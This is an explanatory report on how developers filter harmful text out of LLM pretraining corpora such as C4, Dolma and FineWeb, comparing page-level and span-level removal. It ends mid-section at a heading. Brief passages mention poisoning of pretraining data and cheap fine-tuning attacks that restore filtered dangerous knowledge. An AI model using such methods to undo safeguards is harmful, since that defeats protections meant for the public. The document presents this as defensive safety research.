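# Page-level and span-level filtering of web text, and what language models learn as a result

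## How web pages become training text

Page-level and span-level filtering are two ways to keep harmful text out of the data developers use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of that data comes from the web, which contains racist abuse, extremist propaganda and weapon-making instructions as well as harmless text such as recipes and match reports. A page-level filter keeps or discards whole pages, while a span-level filter removes or neutralises only the harmful part of a page and keeps the rest.

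In this report, a page, or document, is the text extracted from one web address, which training corpora (large collections of text) store as a single unit. A span is any stretch of text shorter than a page, such as a word, a line, a sentence or a passage.

### Learning by prediction

A language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

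Pretraining is the first training on a large corpus. The model works through the text one token at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, to which the model gives these probabilities: "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives the loss for a whole stretch of T tokens as an average of these penalties, which in slightly different notation is

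L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all T positions. Training lowers L.

Every token adds one term to the sum, and the formula is the same whether the token belongs to a fact or an insult. Predicting the end of a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies can teach a model that all three are flowers. Predicting many sentences in which a professor is "he" can also teach it to associate professors with men, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. Lowering the term for a slur likewise means making the slur more probable after similar words.

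Each token also serves as context for the tokens after it. Deleting an abusive comment therefore prevents training from raising the probability of the comment's words, and it also removes the context for the replies that answer the comment. Some of the methods in later sections separate these two effects.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers, for instance by training it to produce the kind of responses that people have rated as helpful and harmless.

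### From a crawl to plain text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2007. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that one two-week crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. When compressed, the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes and the plain-text versions take up 5.84, about a fifteenth as much.

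A raw web page mixes readable text with HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and with menus, cookie notices and styling. A program called an extractor picks out the text. The extractor jusText, for example, cuts the code into blocks and classes each as content or clutter by its length, its density of links and its share of very common words. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training corpora C4 and Dolma use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, while FineWeb uses text extracted by a program called trafilatura. The choice of extractor greatly affects which pages are kept. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on the same crawl, then applied the same quality filters and duplicate removal to each output. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

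Extraction also filters content, though unintentionally. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) tested 13 extractors on 1,497 pages and scored each by how closely the words it extracted matched a reference text, with 1 as a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.924 on articles and 0.575 on forum pages. Foley attributes poor forum results to extractors that discard any block labelled as a comment in the page's code, which removes most of a forum thread. On a news site, the same rule may delete readers' comments, including abusive ones, before any harm filter runs.

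Where the comments do survive, they arrive as bare text. Suppose a local paper reports a trial and quotes a slur the defendant shouted, and forty readers comment underneath, two of them abusively. The HTML marks where the report ends and where each comment begins, but the extracted page can be one continuous string with nothing to show which words came from the reporter, the defendant or the readers. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) describe this problem in Dolma. A few of the 30 texts they read closely were conversations between several people with no breaks between posts, so they looked like the work of one author.

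Developers can avoid the problem when the source keeps posts separate, which crawled news pages do not. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) compared storing every Reddit post in their corpus as its own document with joining posts into threads. Models trained on the separate posts did better on the team's tests.

Filters often miss the distinction between toxic text, which itself attacks, incites or degrades, and topical text, which reports on or discusses such material. The trial report's quoted slur is topical and the two abusive comments are toxic, but all three may contain the same word.

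### What a filter decides

Soldaini and colleagues built their filtering software around three choices that anyone designing a filter has to make: what unit of text to judge, how to score it, and what to do with text that the filter flags.

A filter can act on a page, a paragraph, a sentence or a token, but software may not define these units in the usual way. The Dolma software, for example, ends a paragraph at each line break. A forum thread that has lost its line breaks therefore counts as one paragraph, and a filter that works by paragraphs would keep or delete the whole thread.

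The simplest tool for scoring text is a blocklist, a fixed list of words or web addresses whose presence triggers removal. It is fast and easy to inspect, but a word list cannot distinguish a court reporter quoting abusive language from a reader using it as abuse. The main alternative is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples that gives each unit a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which text is flagged. The choice of threshold can greatly change how much text is removed. When Soldaini and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.4 to 0.0004, the share of text removed rose from 5.5–7.3% to 29.1–34.9%.

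When a filter flags text, the developer can delete the whole page, delete only the flagged span, replace the span with something else, or keep it and mark it for later use. One pipeline may combine several of these. For personal data such as email addresses, Soldaini and colleagues inserted a placeholder if a page had five or fewer, and discarded the page if it had more. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the makers of Llama 3 detected toxic text but kept it, and used the labels at a later step. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful text for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. This lack of disclosure explains why so much of the public evidence comes from a few open corpora.

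Many page-level filters score individual sentences or words but remove whole pages. An any-hit rule discards a page if any span in it is flagged. A share rule discards a page only if the flagged share of the page exceeds a set limit.

Two measures describe how well any of this works. Precision is the share of flagged text that is truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful text that gets flagged. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and costs precision. (Where the target is dangerous knowledge and not abuse, researchers speak of a forget domain, which the filter should keep the model from learning, and a retain domain, which it should leave intact.)

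Nikolaev and Mattheis show how hard it is to measure precision and recall. They used several language models to classify 200,000 documents from Dolma by whether they met any of three definitions of extremism. Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 390. GPT-4o mini also flagged 280 (22%) of Llama's documents and 217 (56%) of Gemma's. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 texts that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had flagged. Ten were extremist, another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles about extremism or terrorism. By her judgment, precision was one third, or a little over half if hate speech counts as a hit. The sample is small, but two models had already flagged every text in it. The researchers could not estimate recall, because that would have meant checking the documents the models had not flagged. They offer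 their count as a lower bound.

### One page of fifty sentences

Some arithmetic shows why the choice of unit matters so much. Take a page of 50 harmless sentences and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences. Under an any-hit rule the page survives only if all 50 sentences escape, so the probability of losing it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^50 ≈ 39.5%

If a filter discards every page that contains a flagged sentence, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences will discard about two in five clean pages of 50 sentences. Removing only the flagged sentences loses 1% of the clean text, or half a sentence per page on average. A filter that discards a page only when more than 10% of its sentences are flagged would, by chance, discard about one clean page in 90,000.

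Now suppose two of the 50 sentences are hateful and the classifier catches 90% of hateful sentences. The share rule nearly always keeps this page too, because two flags come to only 4% of its sentences, and both hateful sentences go into training. The any-hit rule discards the page more than 99% of the time, since catching either sentence is enough. Span removal deletes both sentences 81% of the time and otherwise leaves at least one behind. On any page with more than one harmful sentence, the any-hit rule can remove a sentence the classifier missed by catching another one, which span removal can't do.

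When hateful text is rare, filtering deletes more clean text for each hateful sentence it removes. In a thousand such pages, of which ten contain two hateful sentences each, span removal deletes about 18 hateful sentences and 500 clean ones. The any-hit rule removes practically all 20 hateful sentences, but also about 20,000 clean ones, most of them on the some 390 wholly clean pages it discards. Both methods have low precision because clean sentences so outnumber hateful ones that even a 1% error rate produces far more false positives than true hits.

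The same any-hit rule also discards more clean documents when the documents are longer. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of ten corpora, reports a median document length of 227 tokens in C4, 634 in OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) and 4,538 in S2ORC (academic papers). At 20 tokens to a sentence, the rule would discard about 10%, 27% and 90% of clean documents of those lengths.

Real errors cluster on particular pages, but all these sums assume that they are independent. Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English, as Jurafsky and Martin note, and a page in one dialect, or on one sensitive subject, is likely to repeat whatever triggered the first mistake. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags a quarter of the sentences on one clean page in fifty, and 0.5% of the sentences on the rest. The average error rate is still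 about 1%, but the any-hit rule now discards about 24% of clean pages instead of 39.5%, because many of the false flags fall on pages that it would discard anyway. The share rule does worse than before, discarding about 2% of clean pages, nearly all of them from the group with the high error rate. Span removal still loses 1% of clean text overall, but it loses a quarter of the text in that group.

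Developers and researchers take four positions on what to do with a page like the trial report. Some would discard the whole page, accepting the loss of clean text to let less harm through. Others would cut out only the flagged span. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents this as a way to reach the same recall with higher precision. A third group would keep the passage in some form but change what the model learns from it, by leaving its tokens out of the loss, rewriting it or attaching a label. A fourth would leave toxic text in the pretraining data and correct the model's behaviour in post-training, because they think a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it.

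## What C4, Dolma and FineWeb remove, and in what units

Three open English corpora show in detail how developers filter web text. Google researchers built C4 (about 156 billion tokens) in 2019, the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma (3 trillion), and Hugging Face released FineWeb (15 trillion) in 2024. Most of their filtering rules target menus, error messages, repeated text and pages in other languages, rather than harmful text. The three corpora filter harmful text in different units. C4 discards a whole page if it contains one listed word, Dolma deletes single sentences, and FineWeb leaves out pages whose addresses appear on a list of adult sites.

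### C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a model called T5. They started with Common Crawl's plain text for April 2019 and found that most of it was not natural language. They cleaned it with simple rules that remove either single lines or whole pages.

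| Trigger | What C4 removes |
|---|---|
| A line does not end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The line |
| A line has fewer than three words | The line |
| A line contains the word "Javascript" | The line |
| The same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus | Every copy but one |
| A page has fewer than five sentences | The page |
| A page contains "lorem ipsum", the usual dummy text | The page |
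| A page contains a curly bracket | The page |
| A language detector gives English a probability below 0.99 | The page |
| A page contains any word on a blocklist | The page |

How much text a filter removes mostly depends on what its trigger suggests about the rest of the page. Many pages carried a warning to enable Javascript, so Raffel and colleagues removed the line with the warning and kept the article. They discarded the whole page if it contained a curly bracket, which suggests program code, or a blocklisted word. They described offensive language, along with placeholder text and source code, as unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind, such as translation and summarisation, so their stated reason for removing it had little to do with safety.

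The blocklist, called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). It contains slurs, but also "sex" and "porn". Blocking a word needlessly does little harm in autocomplete, because the user can still type the word in full, but in C4 it removes the whole page.

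Dodge and colleagues also published a version of C4 without the blocklist, and comparing the two versions shows how much the blocklist removes. With every other rule in force, the corpus has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens. Adding the blocklist leaves 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages average about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A rule that discards a page for a single listed word should produce a gap of this kind, since a longer page has more chances to contain one. Pages that use such words often, such as erotic stories, may also be long for other reasons, though less than a third of the discarded pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled fell into largely sexual groups. The other rules remove far more than the blocklist does, cutting the English text of the crawl from 1.4 trillion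 tokens to 198 billion.

C4 would remove the whole trial report, along with its forty comments, if the slur is on the blocklist, whether the defendant or a reader used it. But the line rules delete lines that don't end in punctuation, and web comments often don't. If those rules run before the blocklist, they would delete an abusive comment that lacks end punctuation, and C4 would not remove the page because of it.

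### Dolma

Soldaini and colleagues trained two toxicity classifiers instead of adopting C4's word list. They used fastText, a library for fast and fairly simple text classifiers, and trained on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of forum comments that each have zero or more of the tags "toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate".

The names of Dolma's two classifiers, "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), don't fit well. The "hate" classifier learned to flag every tagged comment except those tagged only as obscene, so an ordinary insult counts as hate. The "NSFW" classifier learned to flag comments with the "obscene" tag. As Soldaini and colleagues point out, it detects toxic text that mentions sexual or obscene topics, not sexual text in general. Dolma could therefore keep the whole of an explicit but friendly story that C4 would discard for its vocabulary.

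The software splits each page into sentences, scores every sentence with both classifiers, deletes those above the threshold and keeps the rest of the page, so most of the trial report would remain. The filter should delete the two abusive comments, but it may also delete the sentence that quotes the defendant, because the classifier scores that sentence without the context showing that a reporter is quoting.

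Soldaini and colleagues call their thresholds of 0.4 and 0.0004 "High" and "Low". The high threshold removes about 6% of the text, and the low one removes about a third. The values are so far apart because the scores cluster near 0 and near 1. After checking Reddit comments, the team concluded that any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would give similar results. The low threshold also removes sentences that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless.

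Models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but Soldaini and colleagues chose the higher, more lenient toxicity threshold of 0.4. They wanted a corpus of 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and to their surprise Dolma's filters overlapped very little, so together the filters removed much more text than any one alone. Dolma's two sets of quality rules flag 15.23% and 22.73% of characters. If these rules and the toxicity filter all flagged text independently, roughly 61% of the text would remain with the high threshold and 45% with the low one. If the low threshold already removed everything the quality rules flagged, roughly 68% would remain. The team planned to start later versions with more of Common Crawl so that they could use stricter thresholds.

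The better benchmark results probably did not come from removing toxicity. All the additional text that the low threshold removes scores below 0.4, and most of it probably scores close to 0. The stricter filter may work partly as a filter against informal or badly written text.

Dolma removes clutter in several units. It first uses an existing pipeline called CCNet to remove paragraphs that recur across many pages. These are mainly headers and navigation menus, and they make up about 70% of all paragraphs. Dolma then applies rules that DeepMind developed for its Gopher model to discard whole pages, such as those with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or those where more than 90% of lines start with a bullet point.

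Soldaini and colleagues kept only the punctuation rule from C4, and they describe it in two ways. In the main text of their paper, the rule removes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. In the datasheet, it discards pages on which more than half of the lines lack final punctuation. If a recipe page had twenty lines of ingredients without final punctuation and ten lines of instructions ending in full stops, the paragraph version would delete only the ingredients, while the page version would discard the whole page. Both descriptions give the same figure, 22.73%, so it is unclear from the paper which version the team ran.

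For the Reddit part of the corpus, the team also left out posts that moderators had removed or that authors had marked "over 18", and everything from 26,123 banned or NSFW communities. They counted a community as NSFW if more than 10% of its posts had that tag. This rule applies to whole communities, so it also removes harmless posts because of what other people wrote there.

Dolma also includes C4, which Soldaini and colleagues ran through most of their own web pipeline. C4's filter had already removed pages with a blocklisted word, and the Dolma pipeline then removed any remaining sentences that scored above 0.4.

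### Dolma's rule for personal data

The rule for personal data can remove either spans or whole pages. Soldaini and colleagues search each page for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They replace each match with a placeholder that names the type of data, but discard the page if it has more than five matches. They search with fixed text patterns because running a detection model over the whole corpus would take too long.

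According to the Dolma paper, a page full of phone numbers and email addresses is more likely to reveal other kinds of personal information, which the patterns cannot find, so Dolma discards pages above the limit. On pages with fewer matches, it replaces each match with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the text. It treats only a large number of matches as evidence about the rest of the page. The rule masks matches on 0.02% of pages and discards 0.001%. The team found no difference in model performance between deleting the matches and masking them.

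The limit is a fixed number of matches regardless of page length, so long pages are more likely to exceed it. A long conference programme with six email addresses is removed, while a page containing little but five phone numbers is kept with the numbers masked. Where masking seemed unsuitable, the team removed the whole document instead. This applied to Reddit posts with any match, because the posts are short, and to code files containing a password or similar secret.

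None of the three corpora uses this kind of rule for abuse, though the same reasoning would apply. A single hateful sentence on a page may be a stray comment, but a page with twenty is more likely to contain others that the classifier missed.

### FineWeb

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) chose their rules mainly by experiment. They trained more than 70 small models, changing one step of the data processing at a time, and kept the steps that improved benchmark scores. None of these benchmarks measured how toxic the models were.

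FineWeb's only described measure against harmful text is a blocklist of web addresses, maintained at a university in Toulouse and used to remove adult content. FineWeb's listed processing steps include neither a bad-word rule nor a toxicity classifier. According to the datasheet, the developers tried to limit toxic text by filtering "on the URL level", but a significant number of toxic or otherwise harmful documents remain. Racist abuse passes through if its site is not on the list. The trial report also passes through, because a local newspaper is not an adult site, and so do both abusive comments unless the extractor has already dropped them.

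Penedo and colleagues examined C4's rules against clutter because models trained on C4 still beat theirs on some benchmarks. They applied the rules to a crawl from 2019. The punctuation rule gave the largest single improvement, but it deleted around 30% of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule deleted 2.8%, and the rules on "lorem ipsum", Javascript and policy notices deleted less than 0.5% each. Together, the tested rules other than the punctuation rule deleted about 7% and did better than the punctuation rule alone. Penedo and colleagues kept this combination and looked for a way to filter by punctuation that deleted fewer tokens.

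To find one, they compared more than 50 statistics across two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of noticeably lower quality than the other. Pages with few lines ending in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, especially pages where the share was below 12%. FineWeb therefore discards a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and otherwise keeps all its lines. The new rule deletes 10.14% of tokens, about a third of what C4's rule deletes. It keeps the whole recipe with ten punctuated lines out of thirty, including the ingredients. It also keeps any leftover menu text on the page, but FineWeb has less of that because its extractor removes more menus than Common Crawl's does.

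Two more rules apply to whole pages. One discards a page if repeated lines make up at least 10% of its characters, and the other if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The three rules together delete about 22% of tokens. Penedo and colleagues instead filter personal data within pages, replacing email addresses and public IP addresses wherever they occur. They don't mention a number of matches above which they discard the page.

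FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, made with a much stricter page-level filter. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and kept the pages that the classifier scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

The team's perplexity measurements allow a rough check of whether such a filter also removes hateful pages. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss L, so a higher value means that a model predicts a text less well. On nine collections of posts from masculinist forums, perplexity was 14–32% higher for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu than for one trained on FineWeb. It was also about 25% higher on a general sample of Reddit and 26% higher on a general sample of web pages. Selecting educational pages seems to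 have made the model worse at predicting everyday web writing in general, with no greater effect on these forums.

### Practice beyond the three corpora

FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, keeps the same approach to harm. According to a guide to the corpus by Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, it applies a blocklist of web addresses for adult content before extracting any text, and it anonymises personal data automatically. An address blocklist is practical for a multilingual corpus because it doesn't need a separate word list or classifier for each language. However, it blocks only the sites its compilers listed, and they may not have covered every language equally well.

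Companies that keep their corpora private disclose much less. Soldaini and colleagues collected what several had published by 2023. OpenAI reported that it had used word lists and its own classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content, from GPT-4's pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey counts GPT-4 among the models with no reported strategy, which seems too harsh. Meta appears not to have filtered toxic text for Llama 2, and left the problem to a later stage of training. It did measure toxicity, by scoring each line of a document and averaging the scores, but an average can hide a small amount of severe abuse. If two lines out of fifty score 1 and the rest score 0, the document scores 0.04.

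C4 removes clutter by the line and harmful text by the page. Dolma removes abuse by the sentence and much of its clutter by the page, and FineWeb replaced C4's most aggressive line rule with a page rule. Apart from Dolma's, every filter for harmful text described here, including OpenAI's, removes whole documents, based on either their words or their web addresses.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) lists the usual filtering tools as keyword blocklists, the hate-speech classifier HateBERT and Google's toxicity scorer Perspective API. It criticises existing moderation systems as designed for single sentences and poorly suited to long texts such as web pages. A developer who uses such a tool to filter pages has to combine many sentence scores into one decision. They could remove a page if any sentence is flagged, if a certain share of sentences is flagged, or if the average score is too high,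 and these rules can give different results for the same page.

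## The case for discarding the whole page

An essay can argue at length that a minority is plotting against the country and use a slur only twice. A span-level filter might delete the two sentences with the slur and keep the rest. People who would discard the whole page argue that the harm often lies in the text as a whole, and that whatever remains of a hateful page keeps its hateful framing. They also think that a page is easier to judge than a fragment, and that the web is large enough for developers to do without the discarded pages.

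### Extremist pages in Dolma

The best evidence of harm that runs through whole texts comes from Nikolaev and Mattheis, who used four language models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen) to search 200,000 Dolma documents for extremism under three definitions. The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, replace liberal democracy, or help others do either. J. M. Berger, who researches extremism, defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's definition lists traits such as intolerance, authoritarianism and a readiness to use violence.

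GPT-4o mini's second check narrowed the range of the four models' counts to 217 to 280 documents. Llama was the least consistent. It flagged 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone, more than when the prompt combined all three definitions.

Mattheis read 30 texts, ten for each definition. Ten were extremist, six were hateful and four were news reports. Four others were violent or fiercely partisan but not extremist, and another four were political discussions from outside the Anglo-European world that she could not classify without knowing the local context. One was harmless, and one tried to make extreme ideas look mainstream. Five of the texts for the British definition were extremist, compared with three for Schmid's and two for Berger's. The texts for Berger's definition included more hate speech.

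A filter that checks one sentence at a time would have difficulty catching some of these texts. One of the ten extremist texts is a long, detailed story of radicalisation. Writers who want to make extreme ideas look normal are often careful not to break any rules, and many of the 30 texts mix open hatred with coded language that only a reader who knows the movement would recognise.

Most of Dolma's text comes from the web, and Dolma's sentence-level toxicity filter had already processed it. Removing sentences can therefore leave an extremist page largely intact. But this may not be because the filter worked on sentences. Dolma's classifiers were trained on insults in forum comments, and they might have missed extremist essays just as often if they had scored whole pages.

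Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about half of the documents that passed both checks contain extremist narratives or hate speech, which is roughly 100 in the sample, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents excluding code, so the same rate would give 2.5 million. Even if they overcounted by a factor of ten, hundreds of thousands would remain. The estimate is a lower bound, since it leaves out any extremist texts among the documents that the models rejected. But its sampling error is large, because it rests on 30 readings and such documents are rare.

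The extremist and hateful texts all came from different websites. Most of the openly extremist sites had only one document in the sample, and more of the texts were comments on message boards and informational sites. A list of banned addresses like FineWeb's would therefore miss much of this material, so a developer who wants to remove it has to judge the text itself.

### Judging a page as a whole

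Pages may be easier to judge than fragments, mainly because the surrounding text can show whether a slur is quoted or meant. Experiments with online comments partly support this.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, asked annotators to label posts from Wikipedia discussions with and without the previous post and the discussion's title. In one experiment, 5% of the posts received the opposite label when annotators had no context. Context didn't improve any of the classifiers the team tried. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found a much larger effect on Reddit, where most comments received a different label once annotators saw the preceding comment. Context also improved their classifiers significantly. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues asked annotators to recognise counter speech, which is hard to identify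 without seeing what it answers.

When context helps, a small amount may be enough. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, a 2022 study of replies to news outlets' tweets, tested the outlet's tweet and the full article as context. Adding the full article did not substantially improve results.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft classify whole web pages as safe, topical or toxic based on their intent. For example, an introduction to ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

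The team first wrote a prompt that made GPT-4o apply these categories, and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. It found toxic pages with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. GPT-4o is expensive to run on billions of pages, so the team used its labels on about 250,000 pages to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier. HarmFormer's scores for toxic pages vary greatly with the type of harm:

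| Type of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Toxic in any category | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not people's. GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages that the experts labeled toxic for hate and violence. HarmFormer's precision would also be lower on a real corpus, because the team left out most of the safe pages when it assembled its data.

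Most of HarmFormer's false positives are pages that report a hateful statement or a violent act without endorsing it, as the trial report with the defendant's quoted slur does. A classifier that reads the whole page can still mistake reporting for abuse, even though the extra context should prevent this. Doubling the maximum input length from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised precision only from 0.86 to 0.88 and recall only from 0.79 to 0.81.

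A whole-page classifier has a clear advantage over an any-hit rule because it classifies each page once, so the risk of wrongly discarding a clean page does not grow with every extra sentence.

Even if a classifier needs to read the whole page to judge a passage, a developer can still delete only that passage. The need for context justifies deleting more only if the remaining text is also harmful, or if finding the exact passage is too difficult or expensive.

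### What remains after the cut

The essay that accuses a minority of plotting makes that accusation even in sentences without slurs. Removing the slurs would leave the framing intact and might even make the essay look more respectable, so discarding such a page is safer.

The trial report, by contrast, would still be an ordinary news story after a filter removed the two abusive comments, because the hostile framing came from the commenters. The argument from framing works for pages with a single hostile author, but not for useful text that shares a page with a few hostile passages.

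No published experiment appears to have tested the argument directly, for example by training one model on hateful pages with the worst sentences removed and another without those pages. The closest evidence is the Dolma texts, which show that extremist narratives can survive a sentence filter but don't show what a model learns from them.

How much this matters depends on how often useful and harmful text share a page, which nobody seems to have measured. Two figures for C4 give a rough indication. *What's In My Big Data?* counts a document as toxic if a classifier flags any of its sentences, and reports that 5.75% of C4 is toxic by this measure. *Towards Safer Pretraining* uses a GPT-4o prompt to classify whole pages, and reports that 2.1% of C4's pages are toxic, even though the prompt covers more kinds of harm. If both tools were accurate, well over half of the pages with a toxic sentence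 would not be toxic overall. But the sentence classifier was trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter and surely makes mistakes on other text, so some of the gap must be false positives.

Neither study gives the share of a toxic page that is harmless. To measure it, people would have to mark the harmful passages on a random sample of flagged pages and count the remaining words. Nikolaev and Mattheis found that many hateful texts were comments on message boards and informational sites, which suggests that mixed pages are not rare, but 16 texts are too few to estimate a rate. The mixing can also be deliberate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that third parties can add text to ordinary pages and that some of it can reach training corpora.

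### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for removing whole pages is stronger when the goal is to filter out dangerous knowledge. A virology paper may teach a good deal as a whole even if no single sentence looks alarming. Researchers have trained models with and without such pages and compared what the models learned.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The team removed every document that a classifier scored above a threshold, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third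 of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

The fall is only 2.9 percentage points, but the unfiltered model scored just 8.7 points above chance, so there was little to remove. The experiment also shows that a classifier's performance on test documents can be misleading. A prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but when the team used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

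In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger public test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with extra scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion. They targeted biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The biology part of WMDP serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 extracted from papers on the target subjects. It flags any document that contains at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The team either removed all the flagged documents or passed them to the second stage, a classifier that could clear some. Because most documents need only the word search, which takes little compute, even the two-stage version added less than 1% to the compute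 used for training.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Chance is again 25% on the biology questions. The version that shows the options leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other version hides the options, so the model cannot eliminate wrong answers by comparing them, and the researchers instead compare how probable it finds each answer. The filtered models do about as well as guessing on this version. The rise on general tests in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage,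 so it is no reason to expect filtering to make models better.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the filtered knowledge back into the models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the relevant science. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which matters for models that can search the web.

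In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack costs about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering harmed the larger models' performance on viral proteins more, but further training on the removed proteins restored it for $47 to $79 even in the largest. The result may understate the cost of undoing a text filter, because a protein database is easier to obtain than a good collection of weapons research.

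Results from a recent commercial release are less encouraging. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks when it trained the model. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had solved 33.3%. Whether Moonshot removed whole pages or only passages, a model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing text would have taught it.

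These results do not carry over to hate. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text has not protected models in the same way, and suggest that this is because toxicity is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

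The experiments also don't show that whole pages are the right unit to remove, because both teams compared removing pages with removing nothing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* directly compares removing pages with removing smaller units.

### The clean text that goes too

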